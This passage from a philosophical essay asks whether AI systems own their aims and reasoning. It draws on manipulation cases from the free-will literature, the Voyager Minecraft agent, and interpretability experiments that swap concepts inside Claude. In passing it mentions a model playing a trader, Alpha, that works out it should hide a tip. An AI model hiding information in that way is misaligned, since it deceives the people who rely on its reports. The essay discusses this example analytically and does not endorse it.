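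The philosopher Robert Kane objects to Frankfurt's theory using *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The community in the book conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody coerces them, and they are entirely content with their desires, so they fully satisfy Frankfurt's theory. Kane says their wills are still not their own, because the conditioners created their purposes.

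Mele offers a closer test. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, but he deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and implant Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him. When they kill, Sally and Chuck have similar values and abilities, yet many people blame only Chuck. The obvious explanation is their different histories.

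John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to include history without requiring an ultimate source. On their account, a person has guidance control when her act comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they require it to be moderately reasons-responsive. This means that a person acting from it must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and that there must be at least one possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They made the second requirement weak because people often see a good reason and ignore it, but it may be too weak. A man with agoraphobia who would leave his house only if it were on fire meets it, yet it is doubtful that he is free to go for a walk.

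A person takes responsibility for the mechanism, and so comes to own it, when she sees that her choices affect the world, accepts that other people can fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases these beliefs on suitable evidence. People usually do this as they grow up. On this account, Sally took responsibility for the way of deliberating she grew up with, but not for the one the psychologists installed.

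Fischer uses this condition to divide Pereboom's cases. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if scientists programmed him at the start of his life, but not if they are manipulating him directly. Pereboom replies that, intuitively, Plum owns his mechanism about equally in both cases. Another problem is that if owning a mechanism consists in coming to see oneself in a certain way, a designer with enough foresight can arrange that too. Because Diana's plan leaves Ernie's childhood normal, he grows up and takes responsibility for himself just as other people do. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible, so his historical theory of responsibility excuses Sally but not Ernie.

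### Is it the manipulator or the manipulation?

Fischer's treatment of the button case is a soft-line reply, which accepts that a manipulated person is not responsible but finds a difference between her and ordinary people. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that Plum does not act intentionally at all in the button case. He starts from the widely held view that an intentional action must come about in the right way from the agent's own mental states. In an example by Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. Buckareff compares Plum with a man whose intentions reach his muscles only because a neurophysiologist reads them and chooses to produce the matching movements.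 In both cases, a second agent can determine what happens.

This account is plausible if scientists control Plum at every moment, but less convincing if they press a button once and he then deliberates. It also covers only direct manipulation, and Pereboom thinks that programming Plum at the start of his life would be enough to make the case against compatibilism. McKenna objects to soft-line replies in general because the incompatibilist can keep revising the story until the person meets whatever condition the compatibilist has added. The compatibilist could stop this only by showing that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to show that.

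According to some soft-line replies, the victim is excused because another agent was involved. De Marco and Cyr test this with Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight in the same way Sally's were changed. If Natalie is not responsible for the murder she then commits, it cannot be because somebody was using her.

Determinism may not be the reason either. In another of their cases, manipulators give Paru, a gentle woman, murderous values. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or faint. She kills the first, and many people would still excuse her. If they are right, indeterminism does not restore the responsibility that the manipulation took away.

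Stephen Kearns turns such doubts into a dilemma for the incompatibilist. If manipulation itself takes away responsibility, ordinary people in a deterministic world differ from its victims, since nobody has manipulated them. If manipulation itself does not take away responsibility, the incompatibilist should be able to produce the same reaction with a case without manipulation, but Kearns finds that his own examples of such cases don't produce it.

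### Steering, shaping and reading

These philosophers were writing about human beings, so applying their cases to language models is an analogy. Pressing Plum's buttons resembles changing a model's internal state while it runs, as Gilg and colleagues did to Gemma. Programming Plum at the start of his life resembles training a model toward a chosen character before any customer uses it. Plum's strict upbringing resembles learning from human text, though less closely, because most of the people who wrote that text never meant to train anything. Learning from it therefore also has something in common with an ordinary upbringing.

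If Pereboom is right that his cases don't differ in any relevant way, we should treat all these influences on a model, and human upbringing, alike. That is awkward for anyone who says that training prevents a model from owning its preferences but that parents and schools don't prevent a person from owning theirs. If Fischer is right, a preference from training could in principle belong to the model, even though one that a researcher forces on it in mid-computation does not.

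The analogy fails in several places. Part of what is terrible about Sally's story is that the psychologists destroyed a kind person's values. Before training, a model's weights are typically random numbers, so there is no earlier self to override. Its first training is therefore more like Ernie's conception than like what the psychologists did to Sally. Later training does alter a working model, and steering replaces a choice that the model would otherwise have made. But Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that persist through all of Gemma's personas, so it is doubtful that even these changes override a settled self.

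Developers also lack Diana's foresight. Like parents, they aim at a general character and cannot foresee every result, such as GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives. Anyone who excuses Ernie because Diana intended his exact act would have to judge most of a model's outputs on other grounds.

The most important difference between Plum and a model is that Pereboom stipulates that Plum responds to reasons and approves of his desires, while both are open questions for a model. Plum can also revise his character over time, whereas a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so any lasting change in its aims would have to be in its notes or its harness. At most, the thought experiments help us decide whether an outside origin takes ownership away from a system that passes the other tests, and we have to examine a model to find out whether it passes them.

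### A pupil and a proof

All these arguments are about moral responsibility, and owning a piece of reasoning may require less. Suppose a teacher shows a class that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Every odd number is twice a whole number plus one, so the sum is

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)

which is even. One boy learns the lines by heart. A girl next to him follows them, and sees that the two leftover ones make another pair. When the teacher slips and writes 2(a + b) + 1, she objects and the boy copies it down. Later she works out for herself that (2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, so the product of two odd numbers is odd.

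Both children got the proof from the teacher, and perhaps neither would ever have thought of it. But the girl has made the reasoning her own, because she accepts each step for the reasons that support it and would reject it if those reasons failed. We can say this without knowing whether she is the ultimate source of her intelligence. List similarly says that free will does not require control over everything that shaped a person.

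Now suppose that Diana built the girl's zygote so that the girl would follow this proof on a certain afternoon. She would seem to understand it just as well. The doubt many people have about Ernie's responsibility doesn't seem to extend to her grasp of arithmetic. Direct manipulation needn't prevent her from understanding the proof either. If neuroscientists press a button that makes her concentrate, she still follows it. But if they produce each of her thoughts directly, whether or not it follows from the one before, she isn't following the proof, because she would accept the teacher's slip whenever they chose.

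A proof is an easy case, however, because the girl needs no aim beyond getting it right. Plum reasons from a preference for his own advantage, and people are troubled by where that preference came from. Ownership might even require more than responsibility does. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has argued that when we react to manipulated people, we are reacting to their lack of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. If owning one's reasoning means being autonomous in this sense, an outside origin could threaten ownership while leaving responsibility intact.

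So a system might own an inference without owning the aim behind it. Suppose a model playing Shkolnikov's trader Alpha used only its objective and the rule about sources to work out that it should hide the tip, and would have dropped the idea if the rule had been different. The inference could then belong to the model, as the proof belongs to the girl, even though the objective came from Shkolnikov.

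## A Minecraft agent and three conditions for free will

Shkolnikov gave the trader Alpha a single objective. It is harder to separate the aims people gave an agent from the aims it came up with when the agent sets its own tasks, as Voyager does. Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal or storyline in which players dig up materials, make tools and explore a large landscape. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025 that Voyager has what he calls functional free will. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that to understand how such agents work and predict what they do, we need to assume they have free will.

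### How Voyager chooses its tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent, Voyager, from a harness and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They never changed GPT-4's weights, so whatever Voyager learns must be stored outside the model, as text or code.

The harness first sends GPT-4 a description of the player's situation, including what the player is carrying, nearby blocks, and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and then names one task, such as mining a certain number of stone blocks. A second call to GPT-4 produces a program for the task, and the harness runs it in the game. If something goes wrong, the harness sends back the error and GPT-4 tries again. For example, GPT-4 once wrote a program to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. After the error message, it rewrote the program to make a wooden axe out of acacia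 planks.

A third call to GPT-4 acts as a critic, judging whether the player has completed the task and, if not, suggesting what to change. When a task succeeds, the harness saves the program in a library of skills. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs so that new programs can use them. After four failed attempts, the harness records the task as too hard and prompts GPT-4 for another.

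Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, because the agent attempted tasks before it was ready for them. A list of tasks that people had written in advance also did worse, partly because it took no account of what was happening in the game. So GPT-4's choices fit the circumstances well, though it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

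But the designers had already decided a great deal. The prompt for choosing tasks sets an "ultimate goal" of discovering and accomplishing as many diverse things as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. It also prescribes the form of a task and calls for novelty. It rules out building, planting and trading, because the agent cannot see the screen and the critic could not check the results. It also rules out digging a shelter at night. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out, the prompt concentrates on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. Within these limits, nobody told Voyager to look for iron on a particular afternoon. Voyager was like an employee whose manager tells her to find new customers and lets her decide whom to call.

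The prompt also reads as if a human player were asking for advice. It addresses GPT-4 as a helpful assistant and calls the player "me", although no human is playing. Taken literally, the prompt has GPT-4 helping someone else pursue the goal. If anything has the goal, it is the whole system of model, harness and stored skills. List would accept that, since he thinks free will belongs to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain.

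### Three conditions, and how to tell whether a system meets them

Martela takes his conditions from List, who holds that a system has free will if and only if it has all three of the following:

1. Intentional agency: it can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different things it could do.
3. Causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

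List is more cautious than Martela about present systems. He sets out what free will in a machine would require, but leaves open whether any current machine has it. He also avoids Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. In his view, free will is always a property of agents, and there is no separate physical kind.

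List uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as a starting point for telling whether something has beliefs and desires. We take this stance toward a system when we predict its behaviour by asking what it would make sense to do, given what it believes and wants. Suppose Voyager has a wooden pickaxe, there is stone nearby, and it wants better tools. We can predict that it will mine some stone, which we could never have worked out by doing GPT-4's arithmetic by hand. For Dennett, if we can usefully predict a wide range of something's behaviour in this way, it is an intentional system by definition.

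List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one. In the same way, his driving licence is evidence that he can drive, but it isn't what makes him able to. Physicists likewise treat the fact that gravity explains so much as evidence that it exists, and they don't conclude that gravity is only a useful way of talking.

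The evidence is weak if a simpler explanation works as well. Describing a thermostat's mechanism explains why it turns on the heating at least as well as saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. List says the same of a chess computer, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next also explains its moves. (He notes the possible objection that the rule still refers to the program's goal if we need that goal to state the rule.) He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

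By this standard, we should explain some of Voyager's behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. It gives up after four attempts because the program sets that limit, and it stays out at night because of a line in the prompt. Its choice of tasks is harder to explain this way. We could say that GPT-4 just continues the text as an experienced Minecraft guide would. That also accounts for the copper sword, since a game with iron and golden swords might well have a copper one. But to predict what a guide would write, we have to work out what a player in this situation should do next. We are still reasoning about goals and beliefs, but attributing them to an imaginary guide instead of Voyager. We therefore can't tell from good predictions whether the goals are Voyager's or only those of a character in its text.

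List's critics might say that a language model gives inconsistent answers and so has no stable beliefs. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that accurate beliefs may be a good way to predict text, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. Whether it has is an empirical question, and List cites some evidence that it has, including work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal states that represented places and dates reliably across different prompts.

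### Mining or exploring

List includes alternative possibilities because he thinks we already assume them whenever we explain an act by its reasons. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them, and chose one. Some philosophers, including Frankfurt and sometimes Dennett, think free will does not require alternatives. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to take back his criticism of the Church, yet seems to have acted freely. List answers that Luther could have taken it back, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

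But it is not obvious how a deterministic machine could have alternatives. List's solution depends on the level at which we describe it, and Voyager gives us a small example. Suppose that its random numbers come from a deterministic formula, as they usually do in computers. At any moment, Voyager and the game are then in some exact state that fixes what happens next. Let a and b be two exact states that differ only in one digit of the player's recorded position. In both, Voyager has a stone pickaxe, is in no danger and wants to find something new, so at the level of agency we would describe them in the same way, as "deciding what to do". Let D be the set of all the exact states that fit this description. Suppose that

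next(a) = mining  and  next(b) = exploring

Only mining is possible given that Voyager is in state a. Both mining and exploring are possible given only that it is in D, because some states in D lead to mining and others to exploring. The system is deterministic when we describe it exactly and indeterministic when we describe it as an agent. List argues that the possibilities at the level of agency are what matter for free will.

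An obvious objection is that this only describes our ignorance about Voyager. If Voyager is in state a, it will mine, and anyone who says it could explore instead hasn't looked closely enough.

List doesn't discuss the objection in this form, but his view suggests two replies. First, the openness doesn't depend on what anyone knows. An observer who knows that Voyager is in state a can still see that "deciding what to do" leaves the outcome open, because different states in D lead to different results. Second, if our best explanations of Voyager describe it as choosing between options, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those options as we have to believe in gravity.

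The first reply is correct but doesn't go far enough. Saying that a woman is behind a closed door leaves open whether she can leave, because some closed doors are locked and others are not. But if her own door is locked, she can't leave. List would presumably say that the lock belongs in any good description of her situation as an agent, whereas the exact state of her neurons does not. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on which details we include at the level of agency, and the second reply has to justify that choice.

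The choice is especially awkward for Voyager because the harness includes the player's position in the text it sends to GPT-4, so we could say that Voyager knows its position to the last digit. Then a and b are different situations for the agent, and no longer show that it has alternatives. If we include everything in the text, only the random draw leaves GPT-4's choice open, and only slightly. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for choosing tasks and to 0 for everything else. At 0.1, if two continuations have scores that differ by 0.1, GPT-4 picks the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by 1, it picks the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 draws.

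### Borrowed meaning and missing commitments

A wider range of random draws would not impress Keshet, and List doesn't rest free will on randomness either. They disagree about what an agent needs instead. Keshet's full argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its acts as its own.
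3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for moral responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their acts as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet calls the borrowed meaning of a thermometer's reading derived intentionality, as opposed to intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned; it isn't mistaken in the way that a person is who looks into a yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog there.

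It is natural to describe Voyager as mistaken about the acacia axe, rather than malfunctioning, because it used the error message to work out what it could make instead. Keshet would reply that "acacia axe" refers to an axe only for the people who read it, because GPT-4 learned the words from text. This objection is a little weaker for Voyager than for a chatbot, because Voyager's words have effects in a world where they can turn out to be wrong. Still, that world is a game, and Voyager learns what happened there mainly from text whose format its designers chose.

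His argument about commitment is stronger. A person who intends to keep a promise can tell when she has failed to keep it, and can also stand by it or reject it. Voyager has something like the first ability, since its critic compares the result with the task and the harness records failures. But no part of the system considers whether to keep pursuing the ultimate goal. If the designers replaced the goal in its prompt with building the smallest possible collection of items, Voyager would presumably pursue that instead, much as a prompt about being evil reversed Gemma's preferences.

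Keshet's conclusion also covers models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may generate several explanations and choose the most common one, but in his view it does not understand them as competing reasons. He thinks models fail the compatibilist standard partly for this reason, since they do not recognise reasons as reasons or endorse what they produce.

List could reply that we can observe Voyager responding to reasons. It proposes different tasks when the player has different tools, and when a program fails because two planks are missing, the next version gets more planks. If that is not enough, Keshet has to explain what recognising a reason involves beyond changing one's plans in the way the reason supports. He could say that the reason must mean something to the system, but then his objection to compatibilists only repeats his claim about intrinsic intentionality.

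Keshet also rejects the intentional stance as evidence of the agency he has in mind, on the grounds that it shows how we predict a system and not whether its states mean anything to it. This is a good objection to Dennett's definition, but List has already given up that definition. List can say that successful explanations are evidence of real agency, as they are elsewhere in science. Keshet can answer that they are evidence only of agency in List's thinner sense. Keshet gives much the same answer to functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He says a system could have the right causal organisation without its states meaning anything to it. But if neither behaviour nor causal organisation is evidence of intrinsic meaning, it is unclear what would be, and we could raise the same doubt about other people.

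List could also accept Keshet's conclusion that Voyager is not morally responsible, though he would reject the third step of the argument. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral understanding. Chimpanzees, for example, may choose freely without being to blame for what they do. Martela comes closer to contradicting Keshet. He told ZME Science that functional free will makes it more possible to blame an AI, as we blame a dog that attacks a child, although the dog's owner or the AI's developer is still responsible.

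### Having something at stake

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a different reason for denying that language models are autonomous agents. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. Engineers try to turn models into agents by giving them longer memories, planning methods, ways to evaluate their own work, tools, and other models to work with. Voyager, published a year earlier, has some version of all of these. Barandiaran and Almendros think such additions make a model more like an agent but do not give it purposes of its own.

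Their account also has three conditions, which come from earlier work by Barandiaran and others and are quite different from List's. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its own activity must determine what is good or bad for it (normativity). And it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). For example, a bacterium makes its own chemical parts and the membrane that encloses them. Because it has to keep doing this to survive, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. When it swims toward sugar, it is acting on its own behalf. The third condition is needed because something can serve an agent's needs without being that agent's action. A nurse's care benefits the patient, for example, but it is the nurse's action.

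This could provide the difference Shkolnikov needs between a Venus flytrap and a trained model. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that the plant now has to catch food and repair its tissues to go on existing, however it came to be that way. A language model runs equally well whether its answers are good or bad, so it fails only by a standard that people set.

Voyager's character can go hungry and lose health, so Voyager appears to have something at stake. But the character normally comes back after dying, and neither the model nor the harness depends on its survival. The designers did not treat its survival as urgent either. A bacterium has to detect poison early to survive, whereas Wang and colleagues left health and hunger out of the prompt for choosing tasks until Voyager had completed 15 of them.

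A better candidate is the library of skills. Barandiaran and Almendros do not think self-maintenance has to be biological. A person is also a network of habits, which survive because she exercises them and which shape what she cares about. Voyager's library grows through the agent's own activity, with each new skill building on old ones, and without it the agent makes less progress as time goes on. But the skills are stored as files, so they survive without exercise. They are also easier to transfer than a person's habits of caring about philosophy or football. When Wang and colleagues gave the library to another agent, AutoGPT, it completed three out of four new tasks at least once, whereas it had completed none without the library.

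Voyager does best on the third condition. A chatbot waits for someone to write to it, but once Voyager is running, its harness keeps prompting for new tasks without further human input. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that additions like these move a system some way toward being the source of its own behaviour. List requires less initiative than this. He compares a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when awake, to a system that acts only when someone prompts it.

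It isn't clear why having a stake in one's own survival should matter for reasoning. The girl who understood the proof about odd numbers has a body to maintain, but her grasp of the proof doesn't seem to depend on that. The account is more plausible for aims than for inferences. If nothing is good or bad for Voyager, it is hard to see in what sense it wants to find diamonds.

### Where the verdicts part

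All three accounts can agree that the ultimate goal came from the designers. They disagree about the smaller decisions, such as whether to look for iron now. List would say that Voyager chose to look for iron, provided it meets his conditions, even though the larger goal came from a prompt, because he does not require an agent to control everything that shaped it. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises this part of his view, drawing partly on Robert Kane's work on where an agent's choices originate. Keshet would say that GPT-4 generated a sentence that is about iron only for its readers and commits nobody to anything. Barandiaran and Almendros would call the decision an operation, a process that we can describe as serving a goal although the system has no purpose in carrying it out.

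Each of these verdicts could change without the others. If researchers found a state inside GPT-4 that represented the current task, and altering it changed what Voyager did, that would strengthen List's case for agency but would not affect the other two verdicts. If Voyager began to refuse certain goals and kept refusing however the designers reworded the prompt, that would look more like the commitment that Keshet says is missing, though he would still ask whether the refusal meant anything to Voyager. Neither case would give Voyager anything to lose. The designers could delete the program whenever the character starved, but this would not be enough for Barandiaran and Almendros, because the danger would come from a rule imposed by someone else. Voyager would need to maintain itself through its own activity.

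The accounts give different answers largely because they use different tests of ownership. List's conditions are closest to the tests of internal cause and responsiveness to reasons. Keshet adds a version of the endorsement test, and Barandiaran and Almendros add a version of the origin test based on what sustains an aim now rather than who first produced it. Voyager does well on responsiveness when it fits tasks to its circumstances and repairs its programs. It does badly on endorsement, and its result on origin is mixed because it works out particular tasks from a goal it did not set.

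Martela's claim is plausible if free will means only the flexible pursuit of a goal, but Voyager's performance does not establish all three of the conditions he borrows from List. It is hard to identify real alternatives for Voyager without ignoring part of its input. Its performance also does not establish causal control, because Wang and colleagues could only send text to GPT-4 and read its replies. They could see that a different inventory led to a different task, but not whether an internal state representing the inventory or the goal caused the difference.

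## Swapping a spider for an ant: whether internal states cause the answer

Researchers who have a model's weights can test whether an internal state causes an output, which Wang and colleagues could not do with GPT-4. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported such a test on Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave it the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. It presumably had to work out that the animal was a spider, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers found a pattern of numbers inside the model that stood for "spider". When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became 6.

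### Reading a word that the model does not write

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token it could produce next. The lists in the middle layers are harder to interpret because the calculation is unfinished.

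Gurnee and colleagues translate these lists into words with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose we increase one number in a middle layer very slightly. The numbers in the final layer then shift too, both for the same token and for later ones. If a final number rises by 0.3 times the increase, the ratio is 0.3. A Jacobian is a table of all these ratios. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

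J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts similar to those used in training.

The averaging matters because a concept can have different effects in different texts. In the sentence about webs, strengthening "spider" makes 8 more likely. In most other texts it doesn't, but it tends to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. The average keeps this general link to the word and loses most effects specific to one sentence.

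To read a list of numbers h at layer ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the table that the model itself uses to score tokens. The words that come out on top are roughly those that the model is disposed to say, now or later, if the occasion arises. Each token also has its own pattern at each layer, given by its row in the table W · J(ℓ).

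While Claude reads the question about webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, the order in which a person would calculate them.

### How the swap works

A word that can be read from a model's internal states might still have no influence on its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a word to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If "spider" had no influence, replacing it with "ant" would leave the answer at 8.

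The swap has four steps:

1. Take the patterns for "spider" and "ant", written v(spider) and v(ant).
2. Measure how much of each the current list h contains. Suppose it contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant".
3. Exchange the two amounts, so that it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The new list is h − 4v(spider) + 4v(ant).
4. Leave the rest of the list alone and let the model finish.

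The researchers make this swap for every token across a range of middle layers, without changing the text. The same method can change what Claude plans to write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in its internal states, Claude wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

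The researchers then tried 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unstated middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice. This happened in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other cases, the model may have reached its answer by another route, or the pattern may have poorly matched how the model represents the concept.

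### Did the swap change anything else?

The philosopher James Woodward gives the standard account of why such experiments reveal causes. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but does not cause it, because pushing the needle down would not start one. Any effect the intervention has on the outcome must also come only through the thing being tested. If patients recover after doctors give them both a new drug and better nursing, the trial does not show that the drug worked.

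The swap would fail this requirement if the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for 6, because the researchers would then have changed the answer directly. To check, they compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself, at different depths in the model. If swapping the middle step worked only because it also swapped in part of the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

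Another check used representations found without the lens. For each middle step in a set of 90 questions, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average across all concepts. They split the result into a part that a combination of 25 lens patterns could reproduce and a remainder. They call the space of such combinations the J-space. The part inside this reportable space accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variation.

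Swapping the reportable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. Swapping the remainder might have worked by making later layers produce the reportable pattern again. To test this, the researchers held the reportable part at its original value while they swapped the remainder, and the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

The lens picks out patterns by their effect on output, so it is not surprising that the reportable part had more effect on output. But the lens picks out the pattern for "spider" because that pattern makes the model more likely to say "spider", which doesn't guarantee that it also controls how many legs the model reports.

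### What outsiders have found

Gurnee and colleagues studied their own company's models, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights. The best outside check so far comes from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, one of the models Shkolnikov used. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues written at Anthropic's invitation.

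Nanda says that the core claims hold up, and he is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. But the evidence from Qwen is weakest for two-step factual questions, the case that matters most here. Swapping the middle step had a weak effect, and swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If a model has a general representation of Frenchness, it could combine that with "capital city" to get from champagne to Paris without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in depth makes this explanation unlikely for Claude. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed on Qwen, perhaps because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model, but a test across languages succeeded.

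Others have tried only the reading step. The explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) reports that "spiders" was the top word in three middle layers of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts Anthropic's demonstration of the lens, found "spider" in a Qwen model. Neither reading shows that the concept caused the answer. The LessWrong forum post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on that much older and smaller model.

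Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the tool. It has patterns only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model connects them. In roughly the first third of the layers it shows almost nothing intelligible, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or to a fault in the tool. Nanda adds that errors in a pattern matter more when researchers use it to change the model than when they use it only to read the model, because the change inserts the errors too.

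### With and without "spider"

List developed his test for a difference-making cause with Peter Menzies in a 2009 paper, *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. Applied to Claude, it requires both of these statements to be true:

- If the model represented "spider", it would answer 8.
- If the model did not represent "spider", it would not answer 8.

The statement about having "spider" has to cover similar circumstances as well as the actual one. Otherwise it would be true simply because Claude did represent "spider" and did answer 8.

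The swap supports the statement about lacking "spider", though replacing a concept isn't quite the same as removing it. A model with no animal represented internally might still answer 8. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens patterns for each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. So the model usually cannot answer correctly without the intermediate concepts, although the experiment removed much more than one concept.

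The evidence for the other statement is more mixed, because inserting a concept is often not enough to produce the answer that goes with it. The most direct test would be to put "spider" into a question about some other animal and see whether the answer became 8. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with countries. They made the same replacement of the concept of France with that of China in several prompts, and Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been weakly present before the swap.

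One experiment tested both statements about a plan. Claude saw a record of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the lens showed "repeat" and Claude chose A; after a sad one, the lens showed "switch" and Claude chose B. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" patterns reversed both choices. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to List's committee member raising her arm, because the pattern represents what to do rather than a fact about the world.

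As with Professor Plum's button, an outsider who swaps "spider" for "ant" puts a thought into the calculation, and we have no reason to call that thought Claude's own. But Claude then answers 6, which is the right number of legs for an ant. The step from an animal to its number of legs still works normally on whatever animal it receives, so that step could be Claude's own even though the starting point is not.

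### Spanish on the page, French in the answers

An internal state can cause one kind of output and have no effect on another, even when the lens shows it in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model as it read the question. Claude then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish.

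They repeated this with eight passages. The answers about the language changed in essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so someone who read only the lens would have concluded that Claude used the same thought each time.

In other cases, the relevant information doesn't appear in the lens until a question requires it. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. The lens shows no numbers during this task, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers doesn't affect where Claude breaks the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. After they replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in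 the sixties, it answered 65.

We can't settle once and for all whether a model passes the test of internal cause, because a state may explain what Claude reports about the language of a text without explaining why Claude writes in that language. Similarly, a fluent speaker may use the subjunctive correctly for years without being able to say what it is.

### A workspace in the machine?

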